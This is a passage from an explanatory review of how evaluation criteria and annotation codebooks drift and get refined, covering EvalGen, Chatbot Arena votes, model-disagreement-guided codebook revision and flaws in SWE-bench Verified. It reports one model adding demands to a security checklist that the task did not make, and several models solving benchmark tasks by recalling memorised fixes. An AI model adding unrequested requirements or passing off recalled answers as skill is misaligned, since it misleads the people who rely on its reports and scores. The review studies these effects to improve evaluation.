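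The task writer's own ruling may also change over time. In slides titled *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016), a co-author of Structured Labeling, describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's second label matched the first only 81.7% of the time, and six of the nine changed their labelling significantly. Kulesza and colleagues call this concept evolution, because people refine their idea of a category as they see more examples.

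Their tool lets a person postpone decisions. Someone sorting pages about cats can put pages about lions in one group and cat posters in another, name the groups, and later move a whole group from "yes" to "no" once they decide. An assisted version suggests groups and shows similar items. People who used the groups revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than people with an ordinary yes/no form. They had to do all the sorting themselves, though, and one participant in the Sprout study found creating the categories time-consuming.

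About half of the participants in that study said they would use both tools in future. One wanted to sort some items alone first, so that the workers' suggestions wouldn't influence her before she had decided what she was looking for.

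## EvalGen: grading criteria that change as people grade

The concept evolution that Kulesza and colleagues described also affects developers testing a language model, but the examples that change their minds come from the system they are testing. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* while trying out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs.

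A developer who runs a prompt on thousands of inputs can't read every answer, so they use pass-or-fail checks. Some checks are short programs, such as one that counts words, and others are prompts for an LLM judge, which suit qualities like tone. EvalGen uses a small number of human grades as evidence of whether the checks apply the standard the developer has in mind.

### From grades to checks

EvalGen works in five steps:

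1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a maximum length.
2. The developer edits, deletes and adds criteria, and chooses code or an LLM judge for each one.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs.
4. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and outputs that look fine.
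5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. A report card then shows how well the whole set matches them.

Developers can also grade a few outputs before choosing any criteria.

Two measures determine how well checks match the grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they fail. When there are several checks, an output fails if any one of them fails it. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR, which is low if either of them is low:

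alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

Suppose a developer grades ten outputs as good and ten as bad, and GPT-4 has written three candidate checks for the criterion "no hashtags".

| Check | Bad outputs failed | Good outputs failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
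| C | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |

Check B catches every bad output but also rejects most of the good ones, so its alignment is low. EvalGen would keep check A, which could be a mistake. If only two of the bad outputs contain hashtags and the other eight are bad for different reasons, check C is perfect and check A mostly rejects outputs for other reasons. This can happen because the developer's single grade for each output covers all the criteria, while each check tests only one. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately, which would solve the problem but take longer.

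Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help, on two tasks. When the task was writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. When the task was extracting facts from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, both systems caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

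EvalGen did this with 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had grades for every output. But the researchers supplied both the criteria and the grades, so the comparison doesn't show how EvalGen performs for a developer who is unsure what they want. The checks were also unreliable, passing two-thirds of the bad medical outputs.

### Criteria drift

For the user study, the researchers recruited nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a prompt for extracting up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities.

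Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. They were less sure that the finished checks matched their grades, giving answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. According to Shankar and colleagues, the main reason for low confidence was that participants were still unsure of their own criteria while grading. They needed criteria to grade, but they also needed to grade to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift.

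Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and one who graded first found rules that weren't in the prompt. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

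The hashtag rule turned out to raise two separate questions. Some outputs copied "#Nike" from the tweet, while others listed "Nike" without the symbol. One participant had to reconsider whether "Nike" alone was acceptable. Two others disagreed about it, but EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which searched for the "#" character. That check worked only for the participant who accepted "Nike". More grades couldn't have helped, because all the candidate checks were based on the same interpretation of the rule.

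Criteria drift also makes earlier grades less useful, because they may reflect a standard the person no longer holds. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people regrade earlier outputs after changing a criterion, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading.

The sessions were too short to show whether criteria eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. Even experts may revise a codebook for months. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw the same difficulty in *Who's Keeping Score?*, where 12 practitioners refined a model's scores for items such as essays and CVs. One of them wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

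### Learning from outputs or fitting criteria to them

The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have been an improvement, if the outputs showed participants that their first rule was too strict. But participants may also have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they were testing, could manage. In that case, a better model that met the original standard would score no higher for it.

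Writing the criteria first avoids this risk, but people can't write rules for problems they haven't thought of. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. A hand-written checklist caught none of the 12 reports that omitted a real weakness its author hadn't known about. A different checklist, which a model had revised after seeing 36 reports labelled as acceptable or not, included a check that the report covered every other real weakness. It caught all 12, including eight from systems not in the labelled sample.

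In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing outputs affects the criteria people write. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay users who had previously received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a hint on an algebra problem. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then saw answers from three models and could revise or add criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

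Before seeing any answers, the experts drew on professional knowledge to write their criteria. One dietitian wrote that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about clear language and layout, while the models mostly restated the prompt in general terms.

The answers then influenced the criteria in two ways. People, but not the models, added rules in response to mistakes and omissions, as when a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after seeing it recommended in an answer. All three groups also wrote criteria that described features already present in the answers, such as bullet points or a worked example. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell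 from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. The second figure counts only new and revised criteria, so the drop doesn't mean that they abandoned the earlier ones.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are criteria drift or overfitting, which means fitting one set of examples so closely that the result works poorly on others. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute during usability testing, when they see outputs anyway. Models would write only basic checks, based on the prompt alone, because they tend to treat whatever an output contains as a requirement.

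This is a sensible division of work, but the researchers haven't tested it. They also didn't apply anyone's criteria to new outputs, so we can't tell overfitting from learning in this study. A rule against the paleo diet is probably right for any model's answers, even though a bad answer prompted it. A requirement for bullet points may only reflect how these three models happened to write. The models that wrote criteria date from 2023 and 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current models might do better.

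### How standards move over time

Standards can also change over months, even when nobody rewrites a criterion. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

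For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions don't seem to explain this, since the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. A change in who was voting doesn't seem to explain it either, since returning voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. But the data identify voters only by network address and don't include the text of the prompts. Better models probably raised people's expectations, but the study can't separate that effect from other changes over the same months.

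In 2024, voters who preferred one answer chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Asking which of two answers is better therefore seems to give more stable results than asking whether an answer is good enough. That helps with ranking models, but a developer deciding whether to release one still needs a pass mark.

Repeating some items lets an evaluator measure the drift and subtract it. If "both are bad" votes for an unchanged pair of models rise 5 points from May to June, the evaluator can subtract 5 points from other models' June results. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models, estimating the correction for each from pairs that did not include it. The correction reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. They advise publishing the uncorrected figures as well, because users' needs may really have grown.

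The same method is less convincing with few repeated items. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds. Each person also rated one human-written idea in both rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of these repeated ratings was only 0.59, where 1 means everyone gave the same rating twice. Their average rose by 0.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, which could be due to chance. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of inconsistent ratings than of standards moving in one direction.

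Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the first ratings. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but 0.16 points lower after subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so tuning may have raised ratings, lowered them or had no effect. More repeated ideas per person would have made the correction more precise, but would have lengthened a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

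### Testing a revision before accepting it

Repeated items can also show whether a change to the criteria has unwanted effects. Chopra and colleagues built this check into Attune, a tool for scoring text with a language model. Users enter their own scores for selected records, and Attune tracks how closely the model matches them after each revision. But users pick these records while refining the criteria, so a good match may not carry over to the rest of the data.

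Asgari and colleagues had models rather than people revise the checklists, then tested the revisions on separate data. After a model had reviewed the hand-written security checklist four times for gaps and ambiguity, without labelled examples, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. The model had added demands that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. Having a model write its own test reports didn't reveal this problem. In another trial, the checklist gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 such reports but passed only 5.6% of the correct reports from outside that set. A single revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised that share to more than 80%.

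The researchers then tried accepting a revision only if it caused little or no harm on those 36 reports, which came from four of the 12 simulated systems. This blocked most of the bad revisions, but a small sample can miss damage to cases it doesn't include. One revision that changed no verdicts on the labelled reports cut the share of correct reports from the other eight systems that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%.

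A stricter procedure examined each change separately, protected every check that came from a person or from labelled examples, and blocked new checks that rejected a report labelled correct. This kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality, though it used labels from all 12 systems. In a harder test on conversation summaries, the labels came from different conversations than those used for scoring. The share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 68.6% with this procedure, compared with 58.8% when the researchers accepted every revision.

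Protecting human-written checks makes sense when a model is doing the revising, but not when EvalGen's users are, because they often had good reason to change their original criteria. They could instead test a revised criterion on outputs they hadn't seen when they changed it, preferably from more than one model, and regrade some earlier outputs to see which grades change.

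## Tutoring transcripts: using disagreement between models to direct experts

Experts can take months to write a good codebook, partly because they have to read a lot of data to find the cases their rules don't settle. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do much of this reading. Six models labelled thousands of items with an early codebook, and the researchers used the models' disagreements to decide what to ask the experts. Revolt had used disagreement between crowd workers in a similar way, but models can label far more items cheaply.

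The items were tutor utterances from online maths sessions with students aged about 9 to 18. Two experts, both experienced maths teachers with doctorates, were developing a codebook of 29 "tutoring moves", such as giving a hint or asking students to explain their thinking. An utterance that fits none of the 29 gets the label "none". The experts finished a first version in January 2026, then spent six months labelling new utterances, discussing disagreements and revising the rules. The distinctions are difficult even for them, since they initially disagreed on 336 of the 825 utterances they labelled for the first version.

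### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues gave the January codebook to six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model labelled 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers used different companies' models because, in an earlier trial, asking one model to imitate different experts barely changed its answers.

They scored the disagreement on each utterance by normalised vote entropy:

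D(u) = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a particular label, the sum runs over all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels.

Suppose three models label an utterance as a hint, two as a correction prompt and one as an explanation. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the numerator is 0.5 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. Dividing by log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 gives about 0.56.

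The measure scores scattered votes higher than an even split between two labels. If three models choose one label and three choose another, the score is 0.39, while a split of four, one and one scores 0.48. Yet the even split may be a clearer sign that a rule can be read two ways, since stray votes can also come from a garbled transcript.

To find which codebook labels caused the most disagreement, the researchers averaged the utterance scores for each label, counting an utterance once for every model that gave it that label. If a label receives three votes on the utterance above and all six votes on another, its score is (3 × 0.56 + 6 × 0) / 9, or about 0.19. "Revoicing", a term in education research for putting a student's idea into new words, had the highest score, 0.64. When any model chose it, usually only one or two of the six did. The label for telling a student that an answer is correct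 had the lowest, 0.19.

### Three ways to ask an expert

The researchers compared three kinds of expert input. Each covered 12 labels with high, medium and low disagreement, split between the two experts. GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting in each case.

- Editing revisions: the model rewrote the codebook entries after seeing disputed utterances and the six models' reasons for their labels. The experts then accepted, rejected or edited each change. The model had no guidance on which side of a dispute was right.
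- Answering questions: the model looked for recurring patterns in the disputes and wrote six questions about each label, such as what must be present for it to apply and where a neighbouring label begins. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and the model revised the entries from their answers.
- Labelling with reasons: each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances in context and explained every choice. The experts didn't see the models' answers or which label had led to an utterance's selection. The model used the labels and reasons to revise the entries.

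The same six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 utterances whose labels the experts had agreed on during the six-month project. The researchers combined the models' answers in eight ways, including majority vote, and averaged the resulting accuracies.

| Codebook | Entries open to revision | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | None | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by the model alone | 30 | 53.1% | None |
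| Edited revisions, other entries unchanged | 12 | 52.0% | 53 minutes |
| Edited revisions, other entries revised by the model | 30 | 53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Answers to questions, best setting | 25 | 60.5% | 179 minutes |
| Labels with reasons | 24 | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| Experts' final version | 30 | 57.8% | Six-month project |

Editing took the least time but barely helped. Answering questions helped more when the model could also revise other entries that the experts' answers mentioned, which raised accuracy from 58.0% to 60.5%. Labelling with reasons worked best. It helped most on the ten labels that models disagreed about most, raising their F1 score from 0.295 to 0.568.

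The experts rated the questions the most demanding task, at 7 out of 7 for mental effort, compared with 5 for editing and 3.5 for labelling. They also rated the questions highest for revealing distinctions they hadn't considered, and expected the questions to help models slightly more than labelling would. That expectation was wrong, perhaps because judging a case is easier than stating a rule for unseen cases. EvalGen's users had similar trouble settling their criteria before they graded outputs.

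### What three hours of expert time can replace

He et al. say their method shortens codebook revision from months to days, but the experts had already spent those months on the project. They gave their input after finishing the final codebook, and each estimated working about 300 hours on the whole project. They had also agreed on the test labels themselves, although the model revising the codebook never saw those labels. Experts starting a project would have less settled views to explain.

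Both experts did the labelling last, so practice may also have helped. One said that the quality of their responses changed as they worked. The final codebook may have been at a disadvantage. The experts didn't revisit agreed labels when they changed a rule, so some test labels could follow older rules.

The most important missing comparison is with utterances chosen at random. Without it, the results show that explained labels can greatly improve a codebook, but not that disagreement between models is a good way to choose which utterances to explain. A model could also rewrite the experts' final codebook, to test how much of the gain comes from wording that suits models. Rewriting alone didn't help the initial version, so the experts' reasons probably account for much of the gain.

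### Optimising a codebook without gold labels

Automatic prompt optimisation usually has a model propose new wording, tests it on examples with gold labels, and keeps what scores better. New annotation projects have few gold labels, so He and colleagues tried two optimisation methods that instead used utterances on which the models agreed, treating the agreed label as correct. On a separate set of 586 utterances, the resulting codebooks scored 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 55.0% for the initial codebook.

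The substitute labels contain little new information, because the models already agree on those utterances. On disputed utterances, the model has to guess which label the experts would choose, and a wrong guess becomes a rule that every model follows, as happened with the unconfirmed guesses of WingIt's workers.

Giving models both sides of a dispute didn't solve this. For the 336 utterances on which the experts initially disagreed, the researchers gave each expert's label to a copy of GPT-4o and had the two copies debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision 52.1% of the time, which is about chance if the experts always settled on one of the two original labels. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may debate better, but they still don't have access to conventions that the experts haven't written down.

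Optimisation can work when people supply the answers. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combined it with labelled examples and written human feedback. Average performance on new items rose by 13.0 points for one human coder's labels and 7.4 points for another's.

### Whether models and people disagree on the same texts

He and colleagues assumed that strong disagreement between models may indicate a fault in the codebook. Their own check supports a weaker claim, that disagreement is a sign of difficulty. On the 825 early utterances, the majority label from three models was less accurate when the models disagreed more. An item can be difficult because the codebook rule is unclear, the text is unclear or the models lack skill.

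If the rule or the text is unclear, people should disagree on the same items as the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with texts from 14 political science studies. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 models independently labelled 100 texts per study using the same written rules. For each text, the researchers set aside one person's label, checked whether the other two people agreed, and measured how often the models matched the label set aside.

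| Studies | Other two people agreed | Other two people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Each task had only two possible labels, so the three people's votes always produced a majority. When the people disagreed, the models matched the majority on about two-thirds of texts, compared with half for guessing. The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models' vote entropy averaged 0.18 when all three people agreed and 0.55 when they didn't.

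Specialists also disagreed more on texts where models disagreed. Five political scientists labelled texts from two of the studies. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on the texts where models agreed most, but 60% of the time on the texts where models agreed least. This drop is large, though there were only ten texts of each kind per study.

These results still don't show whether unclear rules or unclear texts caused the disagreement. To find out, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one study of foreign-policy texts, adding clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people. The three people had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, which could explain some of their improvement. But crowd workers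 randomly assigned to the new codebook also agreed with one another more than those given the old one, so the original rules probably caused much of the disagreement.

Two small models from 2024 did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because it was more complex. Mistakes by such models could make a clear rule look unclear. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first excluding any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

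### When every model makes the same mistake

If all six models misread a rule in the same way, as crowd workers did with the wolves and foxes, vote entropy is 0 and the experts are unlikely to see the problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

Using models from several companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

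Models can also share errors on questions with known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a harder one. These rates may not apply to codebooks, because the models' mistakes came at least partly from gaps in knowledge or reasoning.

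Evidence from annotation is less direct. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two models with a codebook for classifying political violence in Pakistan, and both did worst on the category "other". This suggests a shared cause, such as the codebook, but doesn't prove one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge made errors in the same places. Literal reading, unstated conventions and shared habits from training were all possible causes, and the data could not separate them.

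He and colleagues' results also don't rule out misreadings shared by the models. With the initial codebook, the F1 score was only 0.660 even for the ten labels with the least disagreement. As a simple safeguard, experts could label a random sample of utterances on which all the models agree. If 5% of the unanimous labels were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time. One error might be a slip, but several errors of the same kind would suggest a problem with the rule.

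### One codebook for models and people

He and colleagues tested their codebooks only on models, and they ask whether a codebook that works well for models would also suit people. Their experts' final version may have recorded mainly what two specialists needed to remind each other of, and omitted what both took for granted. A new human annotator would need those omitted things in writing, just as a model would.

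In Nakamura and colleagues' test, the clearer codebook, which people had written, helped both people and most recent models. Rules that a model writes to correct other models' mistakes can be much harder to read. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), for example, a model added a rule for biomedical text titled "Annotate coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements as DiseaseClass". Under this rule, if a text describes patients with anaemia, swollen lymph nodes and a rash, the annotator should mark each condition separately. A person would probably learn this faster from the example than from the title. Researchers could test a revised codebook on new human annotators as well as on models to find out whether it works for both.

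### Refining guidelines with ten labelled documents

Kim and colleagues produced that rule with a method that needs no expert input beyond a few gold labels. They used three collections of abstracts in which annotators had marked names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical entities. For each collection, they gave a model the original human guidelines and followed these steps:

1. The model annotates ten documents that have gold labels.
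2. Software groups the errors and picks the most common type, such as missed disease names.
3. The model compares these errors with cases it got right, proposes an explanation and turns it into a general rule with exceptions.
4. The model adds the rule to the guidelines and annotates the ten documents again. The process repeats until accuracy reaches a set target or stops improving, and a revision that brings no improvement is discarded.

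On 100 other documents per collection, the refined guidelines raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. The improvement was statistically significant on all three collections for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on none for DeepSeek. Giving models the original guidelines often helped much more. On one collection of disease names, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short prompt, 0.73 with the original guidelines and 0.76 with the refined ones.

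On the ten documents, the rule about lists of conditions reduced one type of missed disease name from seven cases to one, but the revision also made the model mark things that the gold labels leave out. Gold labels give the model the right answers without the reasons for them, so it can easily infer a rule that is too broad. The experts in He and colleagues' study explained their labels, which may be one reason that study's method produced larger gains. The comparison is loose, though, because Kim and colleagues started with finished guidelines, while He and colleagues started with an early draft that had more room for improvement.

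In *Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs*, Bibal, Gerlek and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect. When they used models to improve the guidelines for marking names in noisy text, agreement between annotators rose from 0.593 to 0.84. Agreement figures don't show whether the annotators followed the intended reading.

### Disagreement that remains after a pilot

Annotators can disagree even when a team has tested and revised their guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ANT-A, seven datasets with detailed guidelines adapted from real business tasks. For each dataset, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items and asked about anything unclear. The researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items.

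Fleiss's kappa still ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 on the six datasets where the researchers could calculate it. The lowest value came from a yes/no task about medical privacy. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 80% of its items, so the low kappa probably reflects one answer being much more common than the other. Sorting long social media texts into 15 categories caused more real disagreement. At least four annotators agreed on only 45% of that task's items, even though it had the longest guidelines.

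Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement reflects difficult cases rather than unclear guidelines, because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two readings would typically split annotators between two labels, not five. Three of the datasets also have only two or three labels, so five annotators could not all give different ones.

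One of their own examples looks like a gap in the guidelines. Three annotators classified a payment to the "Leisure Tea House" as "Food & Dining", and two chose "Culture & Leisure". The guidelines put beverages in the first category and leisure venues, including bars, in the second. Annotators are also supposed to choose "Others" when a payment doesn't clearly fit one category, so that answer is defensible too. Adding a sentence about venues that serve drinks would close the gap, although the choice of category might be arbitrary.

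A small pilot can easily miss such cases. If tea houses and similar venues made up 1% of the payments, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. After the pilot, the task writer could have models label all 1,500 items and use their disagreements to choose which ones to review, as He and colleagues did with the tutoring transcripts. The task writer would still have to decide where a tea house belongs.

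## SWE-bench: three attempts at well-specified coding tasks

A coding benchmark grades answers by running prewritten tests. If the task's text leaves out something the tests require, a model can write a correct program and still fail. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has had this problem since its release in 2023. OpenAI tried to solve it in 2024 by removing unclear tasks. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, built a new set in 2025 and wrote the missing requirements into the tasks. In 2026 the company had engineers repair that set.

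### From bug report to hidden test

Many open-source projects manage their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer who wants to resolve the issue submits a pull request, which contains changes to the code and often new tests. SWE-bench's creators collected 2,294 resolved issues from 12 projects written in Python and turned each into a task:

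1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. Software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, so they show whether the patch has broken something else.
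4. The model solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

This method collects realistic tasks with little effort, but the programmers wrote the tests to confirm that their own fix worked, not to grade other solutions. They often settled the details of that fix in discussions that the model isn't given.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting named "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting. The hidden test checks for a warning with the exact text they agreed on while discussing the pull request, including the version numbers in which the setting stops being supported and is removed. A model would fail if it made the setting work, which is an obvious fix, or if it retired the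 setting with a differently worded warning.

### Verified: removing the unclear tasks

OpenAI uses coding scores to judge how much software work its models could do without human help, and a benchmark that underestimates a model could lead the company to miss a risk. OpenAI therefore recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and each developer had to pass a test on those tasks before starting.

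Three developers independently rated every task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was, and again on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could remove a task.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and a few other problems. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from an easier mix of tasks.

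Keeping the harshest of the three reviewers' ratings discards many good tasks. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of good tasks by mistake, all three will accept a good task only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the rule loses about 27% of the good tasks. A majority vote would lose only about 3%. But the harshest-rating rule also catches more bad tasks. If each reviewer spots 70% of those, at least one of the three will spot 97%, whereas a majority will spot 78%.

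OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably "overzealous" but accepted this so it could be more confident in the tasks it kept. That is reasonable when there are plenty of tasks, but the filter doesn't remove tasks at random. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that it also removes loosely described issues that a developer could have solved with more context, and such issues are common in real work.

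The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha from OpenAI's published ratings and got 0.41 for the tests and less than 0.25 for the clarity of the issues. They then tried to repeat the exercise on 840 tasks from another collection. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 882 hours on it, with a week of training and regular meetings to discuss disagreements, but their alpha never reached 0.67, a common minimum for reliable labels. They found it especially hard to judge tests for projects they didn't know well. Whether a missing detail matters depends on what a developer would infer from the rest of the code, which is hard to judge for people new to a project.

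### What the reviewers missed

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported.

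They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. One task, described in an issue from the Python code checker pylint, is to make diagrams show the types declared in the code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the original programmer created and which does not appear in the issue. A patch without a function of that name fails before the tests begin, even if it produces the right diagrams.

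In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task didn't describe. One pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the same function, but the task included the text of only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raises the figure to about 10%. Both figures assume that every task solved by three or more systems was valid.

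The two teams seem to have used different standards. Brand and Denain examined tasks that every system had failed, where flaws should be especially common. Yet they found a lower rate of flaws than OpenAI did among tasks that a single model often failed. Brand and Denain had meant to be strict, but OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, which gives more chances to notice a flaw.

In 2024, three reviewers checked each task and one objection was enough to remove it, so it is harder to explain how 82 flawed tasks got through. One possible reason is that the reviewers could see the original fix when they rated the tests. A function name like "get_annotation" may look like the natural choice to someone who has already seen it.

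### Remembering what the task leaves out

A model can meet an unstated requirement if it saw the original fix during training. Models have likely seen the fixes in Verified, because the code and discussions behind it are public. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting named "edit_only" in Django, a toolkit for building websites, although the issue doesn't specify it. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

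OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, using the original fix to decide what to ask. All three reproduced some fixes in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact lines of a change when told only the task's number. GPT-5's questions might have given away the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the clearest cases by hand.

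A model that solved every sound task and failed the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. A model can sometimes score higher by guessing a missing detail, but gains near or above that level may come from memory rather than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Pro: writing the requirements down

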